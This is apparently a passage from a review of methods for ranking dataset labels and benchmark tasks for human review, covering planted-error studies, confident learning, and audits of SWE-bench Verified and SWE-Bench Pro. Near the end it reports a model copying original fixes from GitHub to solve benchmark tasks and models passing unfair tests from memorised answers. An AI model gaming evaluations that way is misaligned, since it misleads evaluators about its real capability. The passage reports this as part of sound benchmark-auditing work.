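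They built 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were right, and half contained one of five kinds of planted error. They set the correctability and severity of each kind by hand and treated all reviews as equally expensive. They simulated the reviews without human participants, using fixed rules to determine which errors a review could repair from the available evidence.

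| Planted error | Assumed correctability | Assumed severity | Repairable under the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed number | 1.00 | 1 | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Conclusion that does not match the evidence | 0.20 | 3 | 0 of 120 |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0 of 60 |

With a budget of 20%, or 144 reviews, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by review value left 60.0%. There were 360 wrong answers, so even a perfect ranking would have left 60.0% unreviewed. Under both rankings, nearly every review went to a wrong answer, which left almost no room for a difference on this measure.

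The gap appeared when Park and colleagues counted the wrong answers that remained after repairs. Ranking by risk left 88.1% of them (about 43 repaired), ranking by review value left 71.6% (about 102 repaired), and random review left 91.1%. Ranking by risk found errors almost perfectly but did barely better than random review here, because the rules could not repair most of the errors it found.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the design. The kind of error determines the correctability used in the ranking and largely determines whether the rules allow a repair, so the ranking already used much of the information that decided the outcome. Under these rules, a reviewer who recognises a bad answer but cannot fix it also gets no credit for withholding it. In many workplaces, withholding it would prevent most of the harm, so reviewing the hard items would be worth more than it is here.

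When Park and colleagues weighted each wrong answer by its severity, ranking by review value left 66.8% of the total severity unreviewed, compared with 54.9% for ranking by risk. In the run they broke down by error type, ranking by review value caught nearly all of the changed numbers but none of the answers with a distorted scope. Reviewers following it would fix many small errors but miss some of the more serious ones.

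The advantage of ranking by review value over ranking by risk also depends on the assumed correctability. Each correctability value is the product of two ratings, one for whether the evidence contains what a correction needs and one for how clear the correction is. When Park and colleagues shifted the ratings at random by up to 0.1, ranking by review value still left fewer unrepaired errors in every trial. With shifts of up to 0.3, it left fewer in 84.3% of trials. When they raised all the ratings by 0.2, which made the hard-to-correct errors look easier to fix, the advantage disappeared. Ranking by review value then left 88.8% of the wrong answers unrepaired, and ranking by risk left 88.1%.

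## Experiments with errors planted in the data

Researchers often test a difficulty score by planting errors in the data. They take a dataset whose labels are almost all correct, change some of the labels, train a model on the result and compute the score for every example. A useful score will rank the changed examples near the top. Because the researchers know which labels they changed, they can count how many of these errors reviewers would catch by checking any given number of top-ranked examples, without asking anyone to recheck a label. They can also vary one condition at a time, such as the share of wrong labels.

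However, planted errors may not resemble the ones that people make. A program that swaps labels at random is as likely to label a cat "truck" as "dog", whereas a human annotator is far more likely to confuse cats with dogs. Studies of natural errors avoid this problem. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found that 81% of the benchmark items they flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged items.

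The original labels also have to be right. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because fewer than 0.5% of their labels are wrong. In ImageNet more than 5% are wrong, and correctly flagging one of those errors would look like a false alarm.

### Variance of gradients

Agarwal and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on the variance of gradients, which measures how much a model's sensitivity to each pixel shifts during training. They randomly shuffled 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and trained a network until it fitted every label. They then used a t-test to compare the average scores of the shuffled and unshuffled examples. On both datasets, they estimated that chance alone would produce such a large gap less than once in a thousand times.

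That is good evidence of a link between the score and the shuffled labels, but a significant difference between averages doesn't show that the ranking is useful. With tens of thousands of images, even a tiny difference is significant. Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong, and the scores for right and wrong labels are normally distributed with the same standard deviation and averages only 0.05 standard deviations apart. The t-test would give a p-value far below 0.001, but a reviewer who checked the 5,000 highest-scoring images would find about 1,070 wrong labels, compared with 1,000 in a random sample. The gap in the real experiment may have been much larger, but we can't tell its size from the p-value.

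Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the score could help find wrong outputs. They ranked test images by score and plotted the model's error rate in each tenth of the ranking. Error rates rose with the score on all three of their datasets, but on ImageNet the plotted rates range only from about 22% to 27%. The model got about 23% of all the ImageNet test images wrong, so a reviewer who started with the top tenth would find roughly 1.2 times as many errors as one who picked the same number of images at random.

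Computing the score from only the last three epochs widened the plotted range on ImageNet to between about 15% and 27%. Nearly all of the improvement was at the bottom of the list. The score became better at identifying images that reviewers can skip, but the images at the top were about as likely to be wrong as before.

The highest-scoring images help to explain this. Many show an object from an odd angle, in close-up, partly hidden or against a cluttered background. These images are unusual, but many have correct labels, and the model classifies some of them correctly. The score did better when Agarwal and colleagues used it to find corrupted images rather than wrong labels. On handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption, its average AUROC was 0.85, higher than seven of the nine methods they compared it with. The other two both require training a separate network.

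### Random swaps are the easiest errors to find

Seedat and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that most researchers had tested their scores on one kind of difficulty, usually random label swaps, and often hadn't measured how many of the changed examples their scores identified. They therefore built a benchmark, H-CAT, and used it to compare 13 scoring methods on 8 kinds of difficulty. They ran more than 14,000 setups, each a different combination of method, kind of difficulty, share of changed examples, dataset, model and random seed.

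Some changes affected labels. In the simplest version, every wrong label was equally likely. In others, the wrong label depended on the true class or on the image itself, so that a "1" became a "7" or a car became a truck. Other changes altered only the image, for example by adding noise, shifting it until part was cut off, or magnifying it twofold. The most extreme replaced a digit with an unrelated photograph. *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) applies the same three patterns of label error to five text classification benchmarks.

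Random swaps and unrelated images were much easier to detect than image-dependent mislabels and atypical images. Simple arithmetic shows why the pattern of label errors matters. Take 1,000 photographs of cats, 200 of them mislabelled, in a dataset with ten classes:

| Where the wrong labels go | Photographs labelled "cat" | Photographs under the most common wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly over nine classes | 800 | about 22 |
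| All to "dog" | 800 | 200 |
| All to "dog", with 450 mislabelled | 550 | 450 |

With random swaps, "cat" outnumbers each wrong label by about 36 to 1, so the model learns the right answer quickly and every wrong label conflicts with it. If all the errors go to "dog", the ratio is only 4 to 1. In practice, the ratio can be even lower for cats that look like dogs, because annotators are most likely to mislabel those. "Dog" may even be their most common label. The model then learns the error as a rule, and a score based on conflict between the model and the label can't detect it.

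Atypical images are hard to find for a different reason. A magnified digit still has the right label, and if the model classifies it easily, its score will be low.

The last row of the table may also explain why detection gets worse as errors become more common. Seedat and colleagues found that detection declined markedly as the share of changed examples approached one half, and they advise using these scores only when that share is low. The decline was steepest for methods such as the gradient norm, which did well when few examples were changed but fell behind simpler methods as the share grew. Methods that track the model's confidence or margin during training, including the area under the margin, did best overall. Methods from the same family did not differ significantly, so the choice among confidence-based scores matters little.

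Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compare planted and human errors more directly in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. They set the review budget equal to the number of wrong labels, so that a perfect score would miss none of them, and measured the share of errors that each of many scores missed. Three of these scores appear below: the average confidence, the area under the margin, and the score they recommend, which averages the model's probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin from the averages.

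| Dataset and source of errors | Share of labels wrong | Missed by confidence | Missed by area under the margin | Missed by margin of averaged probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, random swaps | 20% | 7.6% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random swaps | 50% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, each class to one other | 20% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-100, random swaps | 20% | 9.8% | 9.0% | 9.5% |
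| CIFAR-100, each class to one other | 20% | 41.4% | 22.2% | 17.7% |
| CIFAR-10N, several human labels combined | 9% | 25.2% | 23.9% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest human labels | 40% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 38% | 31.6% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N, real errors | 19% | 33.1% | 37.7% | 35.1% |

The CIFAR-100 rows show how much the type of planted error can matter. With random swaps, all three scores miss between 9% and 10% of the errors, so a developer would have little reason to prefer one. When every error in a class goes to the same wrong class, confidence misses 41% and the recommended score misses 18%. Unlike confidence, a margin takes the strongest competing label into account, which is informative when the model rates two classes as about equally likely.

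CIFAR-10N has the same photographs as CIFAR-10, with labels from human annotators. When 40% of those labels were wrong, the recommended score missed 12.6% of the errors, about twice the share it missed when random swaps made 20% or 50% of the labels wrong. It missed 28% of the errors on the clothing photographs and 35% on the food photographs. Those two datasets also have different images, and Pickler and colleagues trained different networks on them, so the extra misses are not all due to the kind of error.

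Even so, these rankings could save reviewers a lot of work. In the CIFAR-10N labels with 9% errors, a reviewer who checked the top 9% of the ranking would find 77% of the wrong labels, a lift of about 8.5. A developer who had tested only random swaps might have expected to find more than 90%.

The first two rows of the table suggest that right and wrong labels become harder to separate when more of the labels are wrong, which is consistent with Seedat and colleagues. The share of correct labels that reviewers would check unnecessarily rises from about 1.8% to 5.7%. The score misses a smaller share of errors, but the budget also grows from 20% of the dataset to 50%.

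Randomly swapped labels can also be hard to find. Pickler and colleagues randomly swapped 20% of the labels in seven tabular datasets. The recommended score missed only 0.2% of the errors in a dataset on mushrooms, but 31% in one on fetal heart monitoring. They also tried scoring each example with a model that had not trained on it, which requires several training runs, but found no consistent benefit.

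### How much the ranking changes between training runs

A benchmark result is usually an average over several training runs, but a reviewer works from a single list. Kwok and colleagues compared five-run averages and found that the typical example shifted in rank by only 3% to 10% of the dataset, but covering 95% of examples requires allowing for shifts of 10% to 40%, depending on the score. When they split the dataset into an easier and a harder half, between 5% and 20% of the examples switched halves.

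Scores vary more between runs for hard examples than for easy ones, which is a problem for reviewers because they start with the hard ones. However, the scores of hard examples are also more widely spaced, so a given change in score moves an example past fewer others in the ranking. Combining several scores into one did not make the ranking steadier. Averaging over more runs helps, but it multiplies the amount of training required.

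One of the scores Kwok and colleagues tested was the variance of gradients, which Agarwal and colleagues had earlier described as very stable. Across ten training runs on CIFAR-10, Agarwal's team found that an image's score had an average standard deviation of 0.00000000381, which they called negligible. That number is in the score's own units, so it means little without knowing how far apart the images' scores are. An error of 0.00005 in people's heights also looks negligible if the heights are in kilometres, but it is 5 centimetres, enough to change the height order of many people in a room.

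In their one result on rankings, Agarwal and colleagues trained five networks and found that error rates at each level of the ranking were similar in all of them. After retraining, the top tenth of the list is therefore likely to contain about as many errors, though not necessarily the same images.

The list also depends on the type of model. Kwok and colleagues compared two families of image networks, ResNet and VGG, at different widths and depths. Many examples had significantly different scores in different networks, and changing the family had a larger effect than changing the depth. The scores of eight well-chosen images were enough to tell which family a network belonged to. A team that uses one model to find the likely mistakes of another will probably miss some examples that are hard only for the second model.

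Seedat and colleagues found that scores based on confidence, margin or loss ranked images most consistently from run to run. The same types of score were the most consistent on different networks, but an individual image's rank could still change from one network to another.

### Active label cleaning

Since ambiguous images can use up several reviews, a team with a fixed budget may prefer to begin with errors that are easy to settle. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, published in 2022, tests a score designed for this purpose:

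$$\Phi_i=\underbrace{-\sum_k \frac{l_{ik}}{n_i}\log p_k(x_i)}_{\text{cross-entropy: how unlikely the recorded labels are}}-\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_k p_k(x_i)\log p_k(x_i)\Big)}_{\text{entropy: how ambiguous the image is}}$$

Here $l_{ik}$ is the number of people who gave image $i$ the label $k$, $n_i$ is the total number of labels it has received and $p_k(x_i)$ is the model's probability for label $k$. With invented probabilities for three photographs, the score works like this:

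| Photograph | Recorded label | Model's probabilities (cat, dog, truck) | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear picture of a cat | Truck | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Blurred animal | Truck | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Blurred animal | Cat | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

The first two labels are equally unlikely to be right, but reviewers see the clear photograph of a cat first because its label should take fewer opinions to settle. The third photograph has a priority of about zero. If annotators chose labels with exactly the model's probabilities, the cross-entropy would equal the entropy on average. The score therefore measures how much more surprising the recorded label is than expected, given the image's ambiguity.

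The researchers simulated annotators using labels from real people. For the photographs, they used CIFAR10H, which has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 images. Whenever the score selected an image, the program drew labels at random, in proportion to how often people had chosen each one, until one label was ahead. If 30% of people had called an image a dog, the simulated annotator did so 30% of the time. Ambiguous images therefore needed more labels and could still end up with the wrong one, as they would in real work.

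They also used 26,684 chest X-rays. Most of the wrong labels came from software that had extracted diagnoses from medical records, and the researchers added more by randomly flipping labels within one uncertain category. They treated radiologists' later readings as the correct labels.

Random selection needed 2.5 times as many new labels as selection by score to bring the share of correct labels up to 90% on the photographs, and 3 times as many on the X-rays. Those savings apply to the early part of the work. About 85% of the photograph labels and 87% of the X-ray labels were correct at the start, so reaching 90% means removing about a third of the errors in the photograph labels and a fifth of those in the X-ray labels. The X-ray saving came from the cross-entropy alone, because the researchers left the entropy term out of that simulation. That term made little difference on those images,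 perhaps because there were only two possible labels. On the photographs, subtracting the entropy did increase the number of labels corrected.

Disagreement between models, a common way to choose training examples, was worse than the cleaning score at finding wrong labels. With the same budget, choosing examples by disagreement raised a classifier's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.3%, almost the same as the 68.4% reached with the cleaning score, but improved the labels far less. Disagreement tends to select unusual images and those near the boundary between two classes, which can be informative for training even if their labels are right.

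Another experiment compared uniform errors with more realistic ones that depended on the image. In each case the researchers made about 40% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images wrong and used the score to choose 5,000 for review:

| | Uniform errors | Image-dependent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed images with a wrong label | 97.5% | 86.8% |
| Reviews spent on labels that were already right | 125 | 660 |
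| Share of labels still wrong afterwards | 30.3% | 31.3% |

Random review would have found about 2,000 errors, so using the score more than doubled the number found in both cases. But the realistic errors caused about five times as many unnecessary reviews. They also did more damage to the evaluation of models. On the uncleaned labels, the worse of two classifiers seemed slightly more accurate (46.5% against 45.9%), although its true accuracy was lower (65.8% against 69.9%). Reviewing 10% of the images brought the two level, and reviewing 20% put the better one clearly ahead.

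These simulated annotators are more realistic than a perfect reviewer but simpler than real annotators. Each draw is independent, so the simulation omits fatigue and habits that annotators pick up from colleagues. The researchers also treat the majority answer as the truth, and they note that consistent errors may go undetected because the model can learn them.

The score worked better when the model had first trained on images without labels (self-supervised pretraining). The model then learns general features of the images before it can memorize wrong labels. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) confirms the benefit in a later experiment with planted errors, where pretraining improved the detection of wrong labels by an average of 4 to 7 percentage points in F1 and balanced accuracy.

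### Calibrating the model first

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Poor calibration can distort a review list when some classes are much rarer than others. The model is often too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones, which makes correct labels in the rare classes look suspicious.

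Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, tested the simple remedy of correcting the model's probabilities before computing the score. They used 19 text and tabular datasets, with wrong labels produced by crude rules, such as one that marks any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. These errors depend on the content of each example, so they are closer to real mistakes than random swaps are.

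Without calibration, the scores flagged examples from rare classes more often than others, and calibration made the rates about equal. In one dataset of text messages, about 90% were legitimate and the rest were spam. The five messages that the uncalibrated area under the margin ranked as most suspicious were all labelled as spam, and two of those labels were wrong. After calibration, the top five came from both classes and three had wrong labels, including two spam messages that the rules had missed.

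The five messages are only an illustration. As their main measure, Chibane and colleagues used test loss rather than precision, after automatically removing the most suspicious examples and training a new classifier on the rest. They tried four scores and two methods of calibration. In each of the eight combinations, calibration lowered the loss on 12 to 16 of the 19 datasets and raised it on one to four. On a set of Amazon reviews, for example, it reduced the loss from 0.58 to about 0.34, close to the 0.33 they obtained by removing exactly the mislabeled examples. On some other datasets it made no difference. These results are only indirect evidence that calibration would help human reviewers find more errors, because a classifier may benefit from keeping rare examples even if the number of wrong labels caught is the same.

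Calibration requires some examples that the model has not trained on. A few dozen were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred. These examples needed correct labels, because calibration was as likely to worsen the results as to improve them when the calibration set had the same kinds of errors as the training set. A team using this method should therefore have people check a small set of labels first.

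### Models that have already memorized the errors

The 2022 experiments mostly used small image networks trained from scratch. Many teams now start from a pretrained model, and some receive the finished model without any record of its training. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with two pretrained image models, trained further until they fit 99% to 100% of the wrong labels.

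By then, the usual scores had become much less useful. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, the loss and the gradient norm had an AUROC of only 0.73 to 0.76. Comparing the model's prediction with the recorded label found at most 1% of the wrong labels, because the model now predicted almost all of them.

Li and colleagues looked for signs of a wrong label that remain after the model has memorized it. As the model memorizes the label, the example's gradient (the change it would make to the model's weights) shrinks, but the gradient's pattern across the weights still reflects both the image and the label. A cat labelled "dog" therefore produces a pattern unlike that of typical dogs or typical cats. The method ignores the gradient's size and compares its pattern with the average for each class. It then gives the example the label of the closest other class and computes the pattern again.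 If the new pattern is closer to the new class's average than the old pattern was to the old class's average, the method flags the example and suggests the new label.

This raised the AUROC to between 0.94 and 0.96. On the same CIFAR-10N labels, the method flagged 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the model, and 97% to 98% of the flagged examples were mislabeled. On human labels for CIFAR-100, it flagged only 31% to 45% of the errors, and 94% to 96% of the flagged examples were mislabeled. Reviewers who checked only the flagged examples would see few correct labels but would miss more than half of the CIFAR-100 errors. In nine further tests on text with three language models, the method again outperformed every other score that used only the finished model.

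Teams that control their own training can use a simpler method, scoring examples by their ordinary loss on a copy of the model saved early in training. When Li and colleagues did this with copies saved after only two epochs, before the models had memorized many errors, the results came close to the best they got from the full training history.

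## Studies in which people rechecked the flagged items

When researchers use a program to plant errors in a dataset, they know which items are wrong, but the errors are artificial. They can instead leave the dataset as it is, flag the items that look most suspicious and ask reviewers to judge them, so that any errors the reviewers confirm were already in the data.

Most of these studies don't give the unflagged items an equal check, so they measure precision but not recall or lift. Let $s$ be the share of items that are flagged, $P$ the error rate among flagged items and $q$ the error rate among the rest:

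$$\text{recall}=\frac{sP}{sP+(1-s)\,q}\qquad\qquad\text{lift}=\frac{P}{sP+(1-s)\,q}$$

Reviewing only flagged items gives $s$ and $P$ but leaves $q$ unknown. Suppose a score flags 1,000 of 10,000 items and reviewers find that half of the 1,000 are wrong. If every other item is right, recall is 100% and lift is 10, the highest possible value when a score flags a tenth of the data. If 5% of the others are wrong, recall and lift both fall by almost half, to 53% and 5.3. If half of the others are wrong, lift is 1, which means the score finds errors no better than random selection.

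### Confident learning and ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) carried out an early large study of this kind, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets, concentrating on the test sets that researchers use to compare models. They chose items for review using confident learning, which compares each recorded label with a model's probabilities. The probabilities for an item must come from a copy of the model that was not trained on it, because a model can memorize the labels it was trained on.

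The method first sets a threshold for each class. If $X_j$ is the set of items labelled $j$ and $p_j(x)$ is the model's probability that item $x$ belongs to class $j$, the threshold is the average

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}p_j(x)$$

An item labelled $i$ counts as a likely $j$ if $p_j(x)\ge t_j$. If it passes the threshold for several classes, it counts only towards the most probable one. Suppose the model gives a photograph labelled "dog" a 60% probability of being a fox. The photograph counts as a likely fox if photographs labelled "fox" have an average fox probability of 50%, but not if their average is 90%. The thresholds therefore adjust for a model that is more confident about some classes than others, as calibration did in the experiments with planted errors.

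The method rescales these counts to match the number of items with each label, then estimates what share of the labels are wrong. It ranks all the items by the probability of the recorded label minus that of the most probable other label, and flags the lowest-ranked items, up to the estimated share. The method assumes that the chance of each kind of error depends only on an item's true class. For example, it treats every photograph of a tiger as equally likely to be mislabeled "cheetah".

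Northcutt and colleagues then rechecked flagged items by showing each one to five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw typical examples of the recorded class and of the model's suggested class, and chose one of the two labels, both or neither. A recorded label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose it. Workers checked random samples of the flagged items in the two largest collections and every flagged item in the other eight. The review cost about $1,600 in total.

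| Collection | Items | Flagged | Flagged labels judged wrong | Majority chose the model's label instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (digits) | 10,000 | 100 | 15% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 10,000 | 275 | 20% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 10,000 | 2,235 | 26% | 14% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 29,780 | 2,360 | 19% | 9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 54% | 26% |
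| QuickDraw (sketches) | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 75% | 42% |
| 20 Newsgroups (posts) | 7,532 | 93 | 88% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 1,310 | 55% | 13% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 10.0 million | 533,249 | 73% | 30% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 20,371 | 307 | 90% | not reported |

On average, the workers confirmed that 51% of the flagged labels were errors. These confirmed errors made up an average of 3.3% of each collection, from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in QuickDraw. These rates are lower bounds because they exclude any errors that weren't flagged.

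Precision ranged from 15% to 90% across these ten collections, so the number of flagged items is a poor guide to the number of errors. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues, 2022) extends confident learning to items that can have several labels. It estimates that more than 30,000 images in CelebA, a collection of tagged photographs of celebrities, have incorrect tags. If precision is as hard to predict for CelebA as it was for the ten collections, the true number could be very different.

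The last column of the table is lower because the definition of an error also includes contested labels. Of the 725 film reviews counted as mislabelled, 552 were included because no answer won a majority. The recorded label is the film reviewer's own verdict, taken from the star rating, but readers of these 552 reviews could not agree on whether the text was positive or negative. Only 13% of the flagged film reviews had a clear replacement for the recorded label, so a team correcting labels would find far fewer to change than the 55% precision suggests.

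Many of the false alarms were rare examples, as Feldman's theory would predict. One flagged photograph, correctly labeled "airplane", showed a runway from inside a cockpit, with only the nose of the aircraft visible. Another, correctly labeled "sewing machine", showed a small part of an antique machine. Neither looked much like the other pictures in its class.

### A check of the unflagged images

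Northcutt and colleagues also had people check unflagged items, which most such studies don't do, but only for ImageNet. They drew one flagged and one unflagged image at random from each of its 1,000 classes, though 66 classes had no flagged images. The three researchers and an experienced labeller reviewed the images without knowing which ones were flagged. At least two of them judged each image, and they discussed the 23% on which they disagreed. They spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for a crowd worker.

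| Verdict | 934 flagged images | 1,000 unflagged images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's suggested label is right | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Both labels are right | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither label is right | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| Any of these problems | 41% | 16% |

A flagged image was 2.6 times as likely as an unflagged one to have a problem. But about 89% of the images were unflagged, so most of the problems were in unflagged images. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that closer to 20% of ImageNet's test labels have a problem, compared with the 6% that the crowd workers had confirmed.

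If the sampled rates hold for the whole test set, 19% of its images have a problem, the flagged images include about 24% of those (the recall), and the lift is 2.2. The results for flagged images alone would have been consistent with a lift as high as 9.2.

The score did better on clear errors. Counting only the images for which the model's suggestion was right, the lift was about 3.7 and the recall about 40%. More than half of the unflagged images with problems fit two labels, for example because they showed two objects. The method may not flag such an image, because a model can give its recorded label a high probability.

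The expert review also tested the crowd workers' judgments. Of the same 934 flagged images, the workers had found problems in 453 and the experts in 386. In 103 of their 453 cases, the workers had not reached a majority. They also accepted the model's suggestion in some cases where experts rejected both labels. For example, the workers agreed with the model's suggestion to change one picture's label from "tick" to "scorpion", but the animal is a camel spider, which is neither. Showing reviewers a suggested answer saves time, but it can lead them to replace one wrong label with another.

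### Programming tasks that a model kept failing

A model's failures can serve as a difficulty score too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from bug reports and feature requests in open-source projects. A model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. These tests replace a recorded label, and flawed tests can reject a correct fix.

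OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

They found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a capable programmer. In 35.5% of the tasks the tests were too narrow, in 18.8% they were too wide, and 5.1% had other problems. Narrow tests require one particular way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails immediately.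 Wide tests check for things that the description doesn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

About 82 tasks are flawed, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. All of them had passed an earlier human review in 2024, when OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 candidate tasks, partly to remove unfair tests, and kept 500. Even three reviews may therefore not be enough to show whether an item is sound.

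The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, so its recall and lift are unknown.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, provide indirect evidence about the rest, because they scored all 500 tasks. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, without the results of any attempts to solve it, and flagged the task if both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable solution. They validated this method on tasks that people had already assessed. It flagged 89% of 112 tasks whose tests earlier human reviewers had found too strict, and 4% of 94 tasks that appeared to be sound.

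The two models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. Aggarwal and Hu then compared these flags with the results of the 30 best AI submissions to the benchmark. The models had flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions solved, and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the submissions solved. If the flags are accurate, reviewers who started with the unsolved tasks would find about 3.6 times as many overly strict tests as they would by choosing tasks at random.

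That estimate may be too high. The 94 apparently sound tasks were each solved by nearly all top submissions, so the false-alarm rate on hard but fair tasks is unknown. To address this doubt, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests of flagged tasks and then reran 2,186 failed fixes, of which 61% passed. When they required the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed. The difference supports the flags, but some of the fixes that passed the looser tests may still be wrong.

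### Flawed tasks that models pass

A ranking by failures misses a flawed task if the model passes it, which can happen when the model has seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2, a later model than o3, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for this task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, the model wrote that this parameter had perhaps been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. It had evidently learned about the change from public material and used that knowledge to pass an unfair test.

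A reviewer who looked only at the tasks GPT-5.2 had failed would have skipped these 31. If all 31 are among the 82 flawed tasks that o3's failures helped to expose, the reviewer would have missed at least 38% of them. GPT-5.2 is the better model, but its failures would have been less useful than o3's for finding errors. The same problem occurred in the experiments by Li and colleagues, where models that had memorized wrong labels reproduced almost all of them.

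Switching to another company's model might not help. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. Memorization may also have let o3 consistently solve some flawed tasks, which is another reason to treat 16% as a minimum.

Aggarwal and Hu point out that a model may pass an unfair test by guessing the missing detail or inferring it from the surrounding code, as well as by memorization. To separate recall from inference, they suggest asking models for the detail with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times.

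Some models look up the answer while they work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the original fixes from GitHub, the website that hosts the code, on 351 of the tasks it solved in a newer benchmark. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had looked easy only because the answer was available.

Lenient tests cause the opposite problem. They accept incomplete or incorrect work, so a task looks easier than it is. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that software project maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a change for reasons other than a wrong result, so their rejections are not a count of test errors, but they do show that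 passing the tests is weak evidence that the work needs no review.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice in July because of an audit. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on the audit, describes an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Because the filter used more than failure rates, it could also flag tasks whose tests were too lenient.

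Two separate reviews of the 286 tasks followed. In one, AI agents explored the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers examined each task and formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks.

The filter's precision was therefore 87% in the engineers' review and 70% in the agent-assisted review. Both reviews covered the same tasks, so the difference comes entirely from how the reviewers judged them. The engineers were more likely to report several problems in one task. The two reviews disagreed most about lenient tests, which were the most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agent-assisted one.

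Some of the broken tasks are easy to recognize on inspection. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one in which the instructions ask for a single space but the hidden test expects two. Other cases depend on how much a programmer should be able to infer from the existing code, which competent engineers can disagree about.

Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks. The engineers therefore had no sound-looking tasks mixed in with the suspicious ones, as the ImageNet reviewers did, and may have been readier to find fault. The filter's recall and lift are unknown too. The table shows what they would be for both audits under three assumptions about the unflagged tasks:

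| Assumed share of unflagged tasks that are flawed | SWE-bench Verified: recall | SWE-bench Verified: lift | SWE-Bench Pro: recall | SWE-Bench Pro: lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 3.6 | 100% | 2.6 |
| 10% | 69% | 2.5 | 85% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 53% | 1.9 | 74% | 1.9 |

The Pro audit has higher precision (87% against 59%), but its lift is no better in any row. It flagged a larger share of its benchmark, which limits how much it can improve on random review.

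Some evidence suggests that not all the unflagged tasks were sound. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an online post about a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, reports many tests that barely checked the required function. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks. After earlier rounds of repairs, they used two AI-based audits to flag 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking them, or about two hours per task. The team edited 68 of the 200, discarded 89 and left 43 unchanged.

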